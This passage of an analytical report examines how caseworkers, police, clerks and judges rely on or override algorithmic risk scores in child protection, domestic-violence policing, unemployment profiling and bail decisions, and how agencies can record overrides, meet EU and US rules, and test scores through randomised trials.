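The study is therefore weak evidence about the direction of the effect, and much weaker than the randomised trial in Colorado. It also does not test the effect of caseload, because the time limit was the same in both sessions. Comparing the county's busy and quiet days would provide direct evidence on the three predictions.

### Use over time

Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams consulted the score more often over time, while its apparent effect on their decisions weakened. An agency that monitored only how often staff opened the tool would have concluded that it was becoming more influential.

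Haim and Vaithianathan suggest several explanations. Workers may have learned the score's patterns and applied them without looking at the score, or they may have opened it out of habit and stopped taking it seriously. The score may also have become less accurate as families' circumstances and reporting changed after the pandemic. The first explanation seems the least likely, because each worker sat on a screening team only a few times a month. In defence of their method, Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that workers saw the score too rarely to infer much from it.

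An agency could check whether workers had learned from the score by looking at decisions made without it. If workers had absorbed its patterns, afternoon teams would also have begun to decide more in line with the score, narrowing the gap between sessions. If workers had stopped paying attention to it, afternoon decisions would not have changed. The two explanations call for opposite responses, because in the first case the score has trained workers, while in the second they ignore it and the agency still pays for it.

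People who use advice daily can adjust to its quality. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days, and they tended to use the algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. Financial predictions are quick to check, but screening teams had no comparable way to find out whether the score had been right, so neither their growing use of the score nor its fading effect is strong evidence about its accuracy.

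### Spain's VioGén system

The police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" (no significant risk) to "extreme". The level determines how much protection she gets.

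Officers almost always keep the risk level that the software proposes. A 2014 study found that they did so in 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, cites officials for the same figure. Their figure may also come from the 2014 study, which predates the version of the questionnaire that police began using in 2019.

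A low override rate can mean that officers rely too much on the software, that the software is usually right, or that officers have no information beyond what they entered. The rate is even harder to interpret because officers can raise a level but cannot lower it, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Suppose officers disagree with 10 percent of levels and think half of those are too high. They can change only the other half, so the records would show 95 percent acceptance.

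Some agreement would also occur by chance. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If an officer and the software each independently put 87 percent of women in that group, they would agree on whether a woman belonged there in 77 percent of cases (0.87² + 0.13²). An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can also mark a doubtful indicator as present, which raises her level without a recorded override.

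Evidence of over-reliance has to come from cases where the officer accepted a wrong level despite having reason to doubt it. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of women at the lowest level and 14 percent of those at the next one later reported further harm. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been at one of these two levels. This is a serious failure for those women, but the levels were still related to risk. Going by the 2021 distribution, about 85 of the 98 women would have been at the two lowest levels if killings were unrelated to level. On these figures, a woman at a higher level was roughly five times as likely to be killed as a woman at one of the two lowest, even though she received more protection.

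The figures also don't show whether officers could have known better. To find out, someone would have to read the 55 files and note what each officer knew at the time. If a file showed that the woman had described a threat no indicator covered, the case would be one of over-reliance, and otherwise it would be a failure of prediction or of the interview.

### Time, training and incentives in VioGén

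Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to VioGén's data or code. It worked with a foundation for survivors to interview 31 women who had been through the system. Over 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions. Some found the questions ambiguous, and Eticas reports that officers without specialist knowledge or adequate training sometimes asked the questions. The women came through the foundation's network, so the percentage may not hold for all victims, but their accounts suggest where errors can arise.

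Missing answers can lower the score because the software adds up what the officer enters. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a total above 21.9 meant medium risk and a lower one meant low or no significant risk. If a woman's full answers would have totaled 23, but she was too shaken to mention one fact worth 2 points, her risk level would have been low instead of medium. The officer might then accept that level in good faith because nothing in the file contradicted it. More time for the interview would help prevent this error, which more scrutiny of the final level probably would not catch.

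Eticas also cites research from 2020 that found officers relied more on the automated level when the pandemic increased their workload. This is the only direct evidence from VioGén linking workload to reliance, and it matches the laboratory result. But the pandemic also changed police work and violence at home in many other ways, and Eticas had no data on how the extra workload affected women's protection.

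The rules may also discourage overrides. Police must reassess a woman at low risk every 60 days and one at medium risk every 30 days, so an officer who raises a woman's level from low to medium increases her routine reassessments from about six a year to twelve. The higher level also commits the police to more protection. An officer with a full caseload might therefore hesitate to raise it, but this is an inference from the rules, and the audit did not measure it.

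Resources also influence the levels. When the developers set the thresholds for the earlier version, one of their criteria was that the number of women at each level should be proportional to the available resources. A woman's level therefore partly reflects police resources, and an officer who reads "low" as purely an estimate of danger will misread it.

In January 2025, Spain announced an updated system, VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Police must enter more information, agencies can share information more easily, and some victims get personalised protection plans. Removing the label seems sensible, since an officer who reads "no risk" has little reason to look further. The extra questions could make the estimate more accurate, but they lengthen an interview that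 some women already found overwhelming. Officers may rush through the questions unless they get more time.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people shows another weakness of a single override rate. Under 2014 rules quoted by the country's constitutional court, local employment offices assigned each person a profile based on their readiness to work and on facts such as age, education, disability and time out of work. The profile determined what help the person could get. It also set a time limit, 180 days for the first profile, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020).

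AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in many areas the software in effect made the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted the decision to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A national average override rate would have hidden the difference between offices that deferred completely and offices that treated the profile as a formality. An agency that wants to find over-reliance should therefore check whether offices with heavier caseloads override the profile less often in similar cases.

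Whether deference did harm also depends on the quality of the profiles, which neither outsiders nor clerks could easily judge. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that restricted access to such algorithms often prevents people from knowing whether the designers applied the statistics correctly or used reliable data. A clerk with a queue of people waiting and no information about a profile's accuracy has no good basis for trusting or overriding it. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

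### What a manager can change

Managers usually can't reduce the number of reports that arrive, but they can decide how their staff spend the available time. Keppler, one of the researchers behind the joke experiment, told the University of Michigan that leaders should decide whether an algorithm is mainly meant to make workers faster or more accurate. If an office introduces a score to improve decisions but judges staff by the number of cases they close, staff are likely to defer to the score more quickly.

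The most direct change is to give each case more time. In the western county, a team that discussed three reports an hour instead of four would have 20 minutes for each instead of 15, but the county would need a third more sessions. A team could avoid the extra sessions by still discussing four reports an hour but dividing the time unequally. If it spent 8 minutes on each of two clear reports, it would have 22 minutes for each of the other two. The Colorado results suggest that the extra minutes would help most in complex cases.

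The score alone should not determine which cases get more time, because a low score can accompany a serious allegation that was not among the model's inputs. A better rule might be to give little time to reports where the score and the allegation indicate similar risk, and more to those where they conflict. The manager has to protect the longer slots, or staff will use them to clear the backlog on busy days.

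Team review is another safeguard that tends to be dropped when caseloads are heavy. Haim and Vaithianathan think it makes deference to the score less likely in the county they studied, because several people discuss each report. But when the team runs out of time on busy days, the supervisor decides the remaining reports alone, so whether a report gets team review seems to depend on whether the team reaches it in time. A 15-minute review by a team of four uses an hour of staff time, compared with 15 minutes for a supervisor alone. If the county doesn't have enough staff time for a team to review every report, it could choose in advance which ones a supervisor may decide alone, such as repeat complaints that an investigator has recently checked.

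Finally, a manager can remove other work when adding a score. The western county told its teams to treat the score as an additional piece of information and otherwise to deliberate exactly as before, so the score could hardly save them any time. If the score summarises a family's history, teams could open only the old reports that bear on the new allegation instead of opening every one by default. Police who use VioGén could answer fewer questions by hand if the software drew on other government records. A Spanish judge, Victoria Rosell, has proposed connecting VioGén to health and education databases to make it more accurate, which might also give officers more time to listen to the woman they are interviewing.

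## When reviewers disagree with the score

The override rate includes both good and bad decisions to disagree with the score. A supervisor who closes a report that the software marked for investigation adds to the rate whether a visit would have achieved nothing or would have protected a child. This is why the low rate among Spanish police was so hard to interpret.

Estimates of how often reviewers disagree with the score vary with the method. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that Allegheny County closed 34 percent of the cases its tool had marked as mandatory investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, whose research the GroupLens post describes, put the figure at 21 percent of children, using a slightly longer period and a different selection of reports.

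### Comparing cases with the same score

A better test compares outcomes among cases with the same score. Suppose 100 reports score 19. Supervisors follow the default and send 70 of them to investigators, who find serious harm in 21, or 30 percent. The supervisors close the other 30 reports. If they had picked those reports at random, about 9 would also have involved serious harm. If only 3 did, the supervisors could tell which high scores to set aside.

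The supervisors may still have closed too many reports, even if they were good at choosing which ones to close. Three in 30 is 10 percent, and an agency that considers a missed case as bad as 19 needless visits should investigate any report with more than a 5 percent chance of being a real case.

The comparison has to be between reports with the same score. Supervisors probably override an 18 more readily than a 20, so a lower rate of harm among the closed reports could reflect the model's ranking instead of the supervisors' judgement.

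### Outcomes that never reach the file

The agency in this example wouldn't know that 3 of the 30 closed reports involved serious harm. It would know only about harm that somebody reported later. If 3 cases are later reported and 6 more never are, the supervisors did no better than chance, but the agency's records look the same as if they had chosen well.

Removal from home is an especially poor measure here because it rarely happens unless the agency gets involved. One Allegheny caseworker told the GroupLens researchers that "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Closing a report therefore lowers the chance of removal whether or not the child is safe.

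The same study shows how this affects comparisons between reviewers and a model. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. By this measure, workers with the tool were right 46.5 percent of the time, while a rule that investigated every case scoring 15 or more would have been right 51.0 percent.

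But where the rule and the workers disagreed, the recorded outcome was the one that followed the workers' decision. When the workers decided against an investigation that the rule would have called for, the child was probably less likely to enter care, and more likely to be reported again, than if someone had visited. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The measure also reflects the tool's aims more than the workers'. The 4.5-point difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule or the workers make better decisions.

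Records kept by someone else help, as hospital records did in Colorado. Another method compares strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose strict supervisors investigate 70 of every 100 reports and lenient ones investigate 50, and the children in each set of 100 later suffer the same number of injuries. Then the 20 additional investigations prevented no injuries on balance.

This works only if reports are assigned to supervisors at random. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a related method in Allegheny but could estimate only a range, because screeners there did not seem to receive reports at random.

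If a judge grants bail despite a high risk score, the court will learn whether the defendant comes back. But nobody finds out what a defendant with a low score would have done on release if the judge detains them.

### Allegheny's miscalculated scores

A software fault in Allegheny gave researchers a rare chance to see what workers do when a score is wrong. For more than a year after the launch in August 2016, some database queries returned zero instead of the real value, so the calculation could omit a parent's record that the screener could still see. Most scores were still correct or nearly so.

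De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports up to December 2017 and before the launch. The main results were:

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
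| Mandatory investigation, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers followed the mandatory label less often when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with that label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among investigated cases with scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was understated, compared with 15 percent of the others. The workers so seem to have recognised families who needed help.

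Reviewers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated cases with overstated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 57 percent of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, though many of these probably had fairly high correct scores and some would have deserved a visit anyway.

The workers may not have been detecting errors. Allegheny's screeners usually form a view before they run the tool. A screener who had read the father's record and hardly looked at the score would also make decisions that fit the correct score better than the displayed one. But decisions did change after the tool was launched. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the county investigated 58 percent before the launch and 71 percent after it. That is a larger change than the one in the county's own figures, perhaps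 because the study left out reports on which workers had no choice.

However, workers investigated about 71 percent of these high-risk cases even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score had caused the increase, the rate should have been lower in those cases. Either the workers had learned from the tool which histories matter, or something else had changed in the office.

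The investigations themselves could also explain part of the pattern. The scores were recalculated from later records, and a family's file can change after an investigation, for instance when the county identifies a different person as the perpetrator. Such a change could raise the recalculated score and make the original look like an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores much less than the fault did.

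The researchers suggest that the workers coped because they could still open the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners hired since then lack that experience. The fault also affected inputs that a person could look up, so the study provides little evidence on whether workers can spot a score that is calculated correctly but wrong about the family.

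Judges in Maryland faced a similar situation when people made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. In both places, reviewers caught errors mainly in one direction, but the direction differed.

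### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Reviewers who depart from a score can also change how an agency treats different groups. The GroupLens study compared investigation rates for Black and white children in Allegheny under the workers' actual decisions and under the rule that investigated every score of 15 or more:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
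|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The cut-off of 15 produces one of the larger gaps, but the workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's at every cut-off the researchers tried.

The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 staff. Many said the tool gave too high a score to families that had a lot of contact with public services. In one case, a judge had asked the agency to look into a family whose child was already in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because an investigation would have been pointless. Overrides like this could narrow the gap if Black families have more contact with public services on average.

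But frequent disagreement narrows a gap even when it has nothing to do with the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool would investigate a share *r* of a group. Workers reverse a share *a* of its decisions to investigate and a share *b* of its decisions to close, at the same rates for every group. The share they investigate is then

r × (1 − a) + (1 − r) × b = b + r × (1 − a − b)

so the gap between two groups becomes

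new gap = old gap × (1 − a − b)

Based on the study's counts, workers reversed about 33 percent of the tool's decisions to investigate and 42 percent of its decisions to close. If these reversals had been unrelated to race or anything associated with it, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, but it fell only to 9.

The difference arises because workers treated Black children somewhat more strictly than white children when the tool made the same decision. They reversed 31 percent of its decisions to investigate Black children, compared with 35 percent for white children, and 45 percent of its decisions to close reports on Black children, compared with 40 percent for white children. This need not be bias, since Black children with scores of 15 or more may have scored higher on average than white children in the same range. But this pattern makes it hard to attribute the smaller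 gap to workers correcting the tool. One supervisor told the researchers that the reduction was "not the intention, just the outcome".

A smaller gap is also not necessarily better. If children in one group are at greater risk, equal investigation rates would leave some of those children without help. And Allegheny never planned to let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap shows what would happen if workers were removed from the decision, rather than the tool's actual effect.

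### Disparities after adoption

For a county considering a tool, the relevant comparison is between its workers' decisions before and after they have it. Rittenhouse and colleagues made this comparison using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, in Allegheny County from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children but no Black children. After adoption, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points.

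The county introduced the tool for everyone at once, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the two gaps would otherwise have moved in parallel. Yearly figures show a sharp drop when the tool was introduced and then a partial rebound. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023), an earlier draft that included reports up to 2020, put the reduction at only 2.0 points. The draft also disclosed that the county had hired Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan to build the tool and still worked with both on other projects, though it had not commissioned the study.

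The reduction lasted among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65 percent. The default to investigate covers most of these reports, so the disparity fell most where the county had left its workers the least discretion. The gap also varied less among screeners after adoption, which suggests that the tool had the most effect on those whose decisions had been furthest from the average.

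This is in tension with the GroupLens finding, which seems to favour discretion, but a rule at 15 is a different policy from a default at 18. The default covers fewer children, supervisors can override it, and it replaced the judgment of workers who had been investigating high-risk Black children more often than high-risk white children. Defaulting all such reports to an investigation brings the two rates closer, partly by investigating more white families.

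It is less clear whether children benefited. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half. With a comparison group of reports that the county must by law investigate, the estimate was similar but significant only at the 10 percent level.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted closed reports in which a child entered care within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports on white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports on Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 percent for both groups. These results are encouraging, but a child whom nobody visits is unlikely to enter care, so the count of missed cases is incomplete before and after the tool's adoption.

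### Judges and risk scores

Judges in Virginia used risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed judges' sentencing, but that judges also departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests they had other aims. The tool produced no detectable improvement in public safety and did not reduce incarceration. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

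These departures are not necessarily errors. A judge may be lenient with a 19-year-old because young people deserve less blame, even though youth raises the predicted risk of another crime. In an outcome study, that leniency will count as a failure to prevent crime. However, Virginia had told its judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson for HDSI (2021), Harvard's data science initiative. The judges' discretion helps explain why the scores did not do so.

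Judges' discretion in bail decisions appears to have widened racial disparities in Kentucky. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Albright's 2019 study of these decisions found that judges responded differently to the same risk level depending on the defendant's race. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

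Reviewers can widen a racial gap when they override a tool's recommendations more often for one group. Suppose a tool recommends release without bail for 60 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black defendants. Judges reject that recommendation for 10 percent of those white defendants and 30 percent of those Black defendants. If they follow the tool in all other cases, they release 54 white and 35 Black defendants without bail, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 19.

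### The Public Safety Assessment trial

Both court studies relied on changes over time or differences between judges. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. Clerks gave the judge the assessment if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise.

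Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed about 1,890 cases from the first year. The assessment made little difference. These shares come from the study's counts:

| Outcome | Judge saw the assessment | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, without cash bail | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
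| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The assessment may have affected some groups differently. With the assessment, 16 percent of women had to pay cash bail, compared with 21 percent without it. Almost all of this difference was among non-white women, of whom 6 of 73 had to pay with the assessment and 17 of 81 without it. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence on women only suggestive.

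The trial also confirms that a judge can agree with a score without being influenced by it. Defendants with higher scores received harsher decisions even when the judge had not seen the scores.

Imai and colleagues also found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues later used the trial to compare the judge with the tool alone. They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that always following them would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The judge's disagreement with the tool in Dane County was therefore probably useful on balance.

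### Why overrides helped in some settings

One likely reason is that reviewers have information beyond the score. An Allegheny screener who sets aside a high score may know that an investigator visited last month. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Virginia's judges also had such information, so it can't be the whole explanation.

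The effect of an override also depends on the reviewer's aim. Overriding a score because of a fact the model lacks can improve the outcome it predicts, while overriding it out of mercy or blame usually can't and may make that outcome worse. Allegheny's workers also have different aims from their tool, which predicts a child's removal, but their concern for the child's immediate safety is much more closely related to the risk of removal than a judge's view of blame is to the risk of reoffending.

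Racial disparities depend more on the pattern of overrides than on their number. Overrides spread evenly across groups shrink a tool's racial gap, while overrides that fall mostly on one group can widen it. In Allegheny, a screener and a supervisor in the same office handle each decision, and colleagues often discuss doubtful reports. Kentucky's judges decided in separate counties, so one judge's habits could determine how a whole county treated defendants.

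Some of the contrast comes from what each study compared. The GroupLens study compared workers who had a tool to the tool alone, while the Virginia study compared judges who had a tool to judges who didn't. Even if the same people had made both sets of decisions, discretion could look good in the first comparison and the tool could look useless in the second.

### A record of overrides

An agency can't learn from overrides unless it records more than their number. A workable record has a short reason, a second look at some cases and feedback on what happened. Each part can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing when they should:

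| Part of the record | What the agency learns | How it can deter a justified override |
|---|---|---|
| Short reason | Whether the reviewer had a fact the model lacked | Agreeing takes less work |
| Second look | Whether a colleague would have done the same | Disagreeing attracts scrutiny |
| Feedback | How overridden cases turned out | One bad outcome outweighs many good ones |

Reviewers could give their reason for an override by choosing from a few options and adding one line of text. Useful options would include a wrong or outdated fact in the score, important information that the score doesn't use, a recent investigation of the same concern, and a legal rule that settles the case. These options would separate overrides based on risk, which an outcome study can check, from those based on something else. If many reviewers report the same wrong fact, the agency may find a software fault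 like Allegheny's before it affects a year of decisions.

The agency could also ask supervisors for a reason in a random sample of accepted defaults, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing. Suppose an office handles 80 scored reports a day, 20 of which carry a default to investigate, and supervisors override six of those defaults. If each reason takes a minute, giving one for every override and for six accepted defaults would take the whole office 12 minutes a day.

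The second look should also cover both overrides and accepted defaults. If a senior colleague rereads only overrides, supervisors will learn that accepting the default is the safe choice, and nobody will find the wrong defaults they accepted. The colleague should decide before seeing the score or the first supervisor's decision, or they may just defend one of them. Rereading one override and one accepted default a day, at six minutes each, would add 12 minutes a day. The agency could add cases where the allegation is serious and the score is low.

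Reviewers lack feedback more than anything else. Allegheny's screeners did not normally learn what happened to the families they had screened. Rittenhouse and colleagues note a rare exception, when a child died. From such feedback, screeners learn that closing a report can end in disaster, but never that an unnecessary visit did harm or that a hundred closed reports turned out fine.

Feedback on groups of cases is fairer. A supervisor could see that 4 of her 40 overrides at scores of 18 to 20 led to a serious injury within a year, alongside the rate for accepted defaults at the same scores. But 4 in 40 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 23 percent, so the agency shouldn't use it to rank individual supervisors. Pooling the figures by type of reason would be more useful and could show, for example, that overrides based on a recent investigation usually turn out well.

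### What the law requires

European law no longer depends only on whether a person formally makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises.

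In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve outcomes that the score in effect determines. The court didn't say how often reviewers would have to override scores to show real human involvement. A record of their reasons would be better evidence of that involvement than an override rate.

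Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many systems used to decide on benefits, policing and asylum count as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Agencies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

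These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Agencies therefore have time to find out whether their reviewers can do what Article 14 expects. The article requires that reviewers be able to override a system, without requiring evidence that they do so when it is wrong.

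United States federal law exempts some clinical decision-support software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. The software must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images.

Under the FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, software for time-critical decisions generally remains a medical device, because a professional who must act at once may have no chance to review the basis for a recommendation. This would normally include sepsis alerts. The guidance thus treats the reviewer's time as part of the safeguard, unlike laws that merely require a human decision.

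### Green's objection to required human review

Ben Green argues in his 2021 paper on human oversight policies that requiring human review can make matters worse. In a passage quoted in the GroupLens study, he writes that most research suggests "people are unable to provide reliable oversight of algorithms". If so, requiring a person to make the final decision protects nobody and lets an agency justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to that person. When the tool fails, the agency can blame the caseworker who accepted its score, even though other people chose the tool and set the caseload.

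Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show before adopting it that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the plan and reject it. Green does not conclude that agencies should automate the decisions.

The Allegheny studies are the main empirical reply. Workers there disagreed with wrong scores more often than correct ones, and their decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the tool alone would have been. The GroupLens researchers caution against general claims in either direction, because results depend on the task, the reviewers and the organisation. Their finding on disparities is weaker support than it first appears, since almost any frequent disagreement with the scores would have narrowed the gap.

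Another reply is that a weak safeguard may be better than none. If a county is going to use a tool anyway, then without the supervisor no one could see that the child is already in custody. This is a good argument for keeping the supervisor, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint that the supervisor's presence helps the county justify the tool. The GroupLens researchers cite some critics who go further and object to asking whether such tools are fair, because the question leaves the structure of the child protection system unexamined.

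Allegheny's workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could open the original records, they had made the same kind of decisions without a score, and a second person checked each decision. The Dutch benefits officials and Polish employment clerks had little basis for disagreeing with a score. Green's objection is strongest in offices like theirs, and requiring an official to sign the decision does not address it.

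## Testing a score together with its reviewers

A risk score can help a child or a patient only by changing what somebody does. If a screener would have investigated a report anyway, a correct high score makes no difference to the family. The effect of showing the score is therefore

effect = share of decisions the score changes × average benefit of a changed decision

Suppose a score changes screeners' decisions on 50 of 1,000 reports, and each change lowers the child's chance of a serious injury by 4 percentage points on average. The score prevents 2 injuries (50 × 0.04). A more accurate score that mostly agreed with the screeners might change only 10 decisions. Even if each of those changes lowered the chance of injury by 10 points, the second score would prevent only 1 injury (10 × 0.10).

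For this reason, Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a model's accuracy gives little assurance that showing its predictions will improve outcomes. In the radiology experiment described earlier, for example, a model more accurate than most of the radiologists did not improve their average accuracy.

Accuracy measured after launch can be even more misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that a model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms some of them. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40 percent chance of dying after the usual operation. Doctors see this figure and decide not to operate, and 60 of the patients die. Because the death rate among high-scoring patients has risen, the model appears to rank patients better than before,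 although operating would have saved 20 lives.

A useful model can also look worse. If the doctors give the flagged patients extra care and only 25 die, the model's probabilities no longer match the outcomes, because its flags helped the doctors prevent deaths.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What the agency does | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Scores old cases and compares the scores with known outcomes | Whether the live data feed works |
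| Silent running | Scores new cases without showing anyone | How reviewers will respond |
| Trial of the screen | Has reviewers decide past cases with different displays | Whether they behave the same way with real families |
| Randomised rollout | Shows the score for a random part of the caseload | Whether the effect will last |
| Monitoring | Keeps comparing decisions and outcomes after launch | How a new version of the model would do |

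Silent running requires few resources and can reveal faults that a test on past cases would miss. Staff can count the daily flags, measure how often the score is missing and check a sample of scores by hand against the original records. Such a check might have caught the software fault in Allegheny's tool.

Recording scores without showing them to reviewers gives the agency a baseline. If reviewers already investigate most high-scoring reports without seeing the score, the score has little room to change their decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) recommends continuing to record hidden scores during a trial, so that researchers know what the control group would have seen.

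Testing a screen on old cases helps an agency reject bad displays. The agency can find out in a week whether reviewers misread a label, without putting a family at risk. But reviewers who know a case is old have less reason to worry about missing something, and they can't ask the caller another question, so measuring the effect on real decisions requires a randomised rollout.

### The Northampton County trial

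*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial gave supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, a risk score alongside the standard case records.

Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for children at lower risk. The agency received fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

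Supervisors in Northampton intervened more where the score was highest, which is closer to what most people would expect from a risk score than the pattern in Colorado. There, the score seems to have reduced harm without leading teams to investigate more high-scoring children.

The fall in later reports is good news, but it could partly result from placing more children in foster care. Suppose supervisors place 20 of 100 high-risk children without the score and 30 with it. Suppose also that 40 percent of the children left at home are reported again within a year, compared with 10 percent of those in foster care. The number of children reported again then falls from 34 to 31, even though the score has made neither home nor foster care any safer. The additional children placed may well be safer, but showing this would require another measure of harm and some account of how the separation harmed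 them.

The finding on race also calls for caution, because a trial that finds no evidence of wider disparities may have missed a moderate increase. To detect a difference between a score's effects on two equally large groups, a trial needs about four times as many cases as it needs to detect an average effect of the same size.

### The Douglas County trial

In the Douglas County trial, the county randomly decided which screening teams could see the score on a given day. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). The meeting transcripts described earlier come from this trial.

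Grimon and Mills report that discussions in the trial were slightly shorter and that investigation rates changed somewhat. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2023 draft that put the time saved at about 5 percent per report. For an average discussion of 12 minutes, that is about 36 seconds.

The trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes, which Grimon and Mills attribute to pandemic disruption and the method of randomisation. The lack of a measurable effect is therefore not evidence that the score failed to help children. Still, the transcripts suggest that any effect was small, since Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score.

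### Families who return

Randomising by team and day is easy to run, because a supervisor only has to know whether the team may open the tool that day. But many families are reported more than once. If each discussion has an even chance of including the score, a family has a 75 percent chance of at least one discussion with it after two reports, and an 88 percent chance after three. The control group for long-term outcomes therefore gradually loses most of its families.

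Suppose every family is reported twice, and each discussion with the score lowers the child's chance of a later injury by 1 percentage point. If the agency randomises by household, one group has the score both times and the other never does, so the difference is 2 points. If it randomises by team and day and compares families by their first discussion, half the families in each group have the score at their second discussion, so the difference is only 1 point. Detecting this smaller difference takes about four times as many cases.

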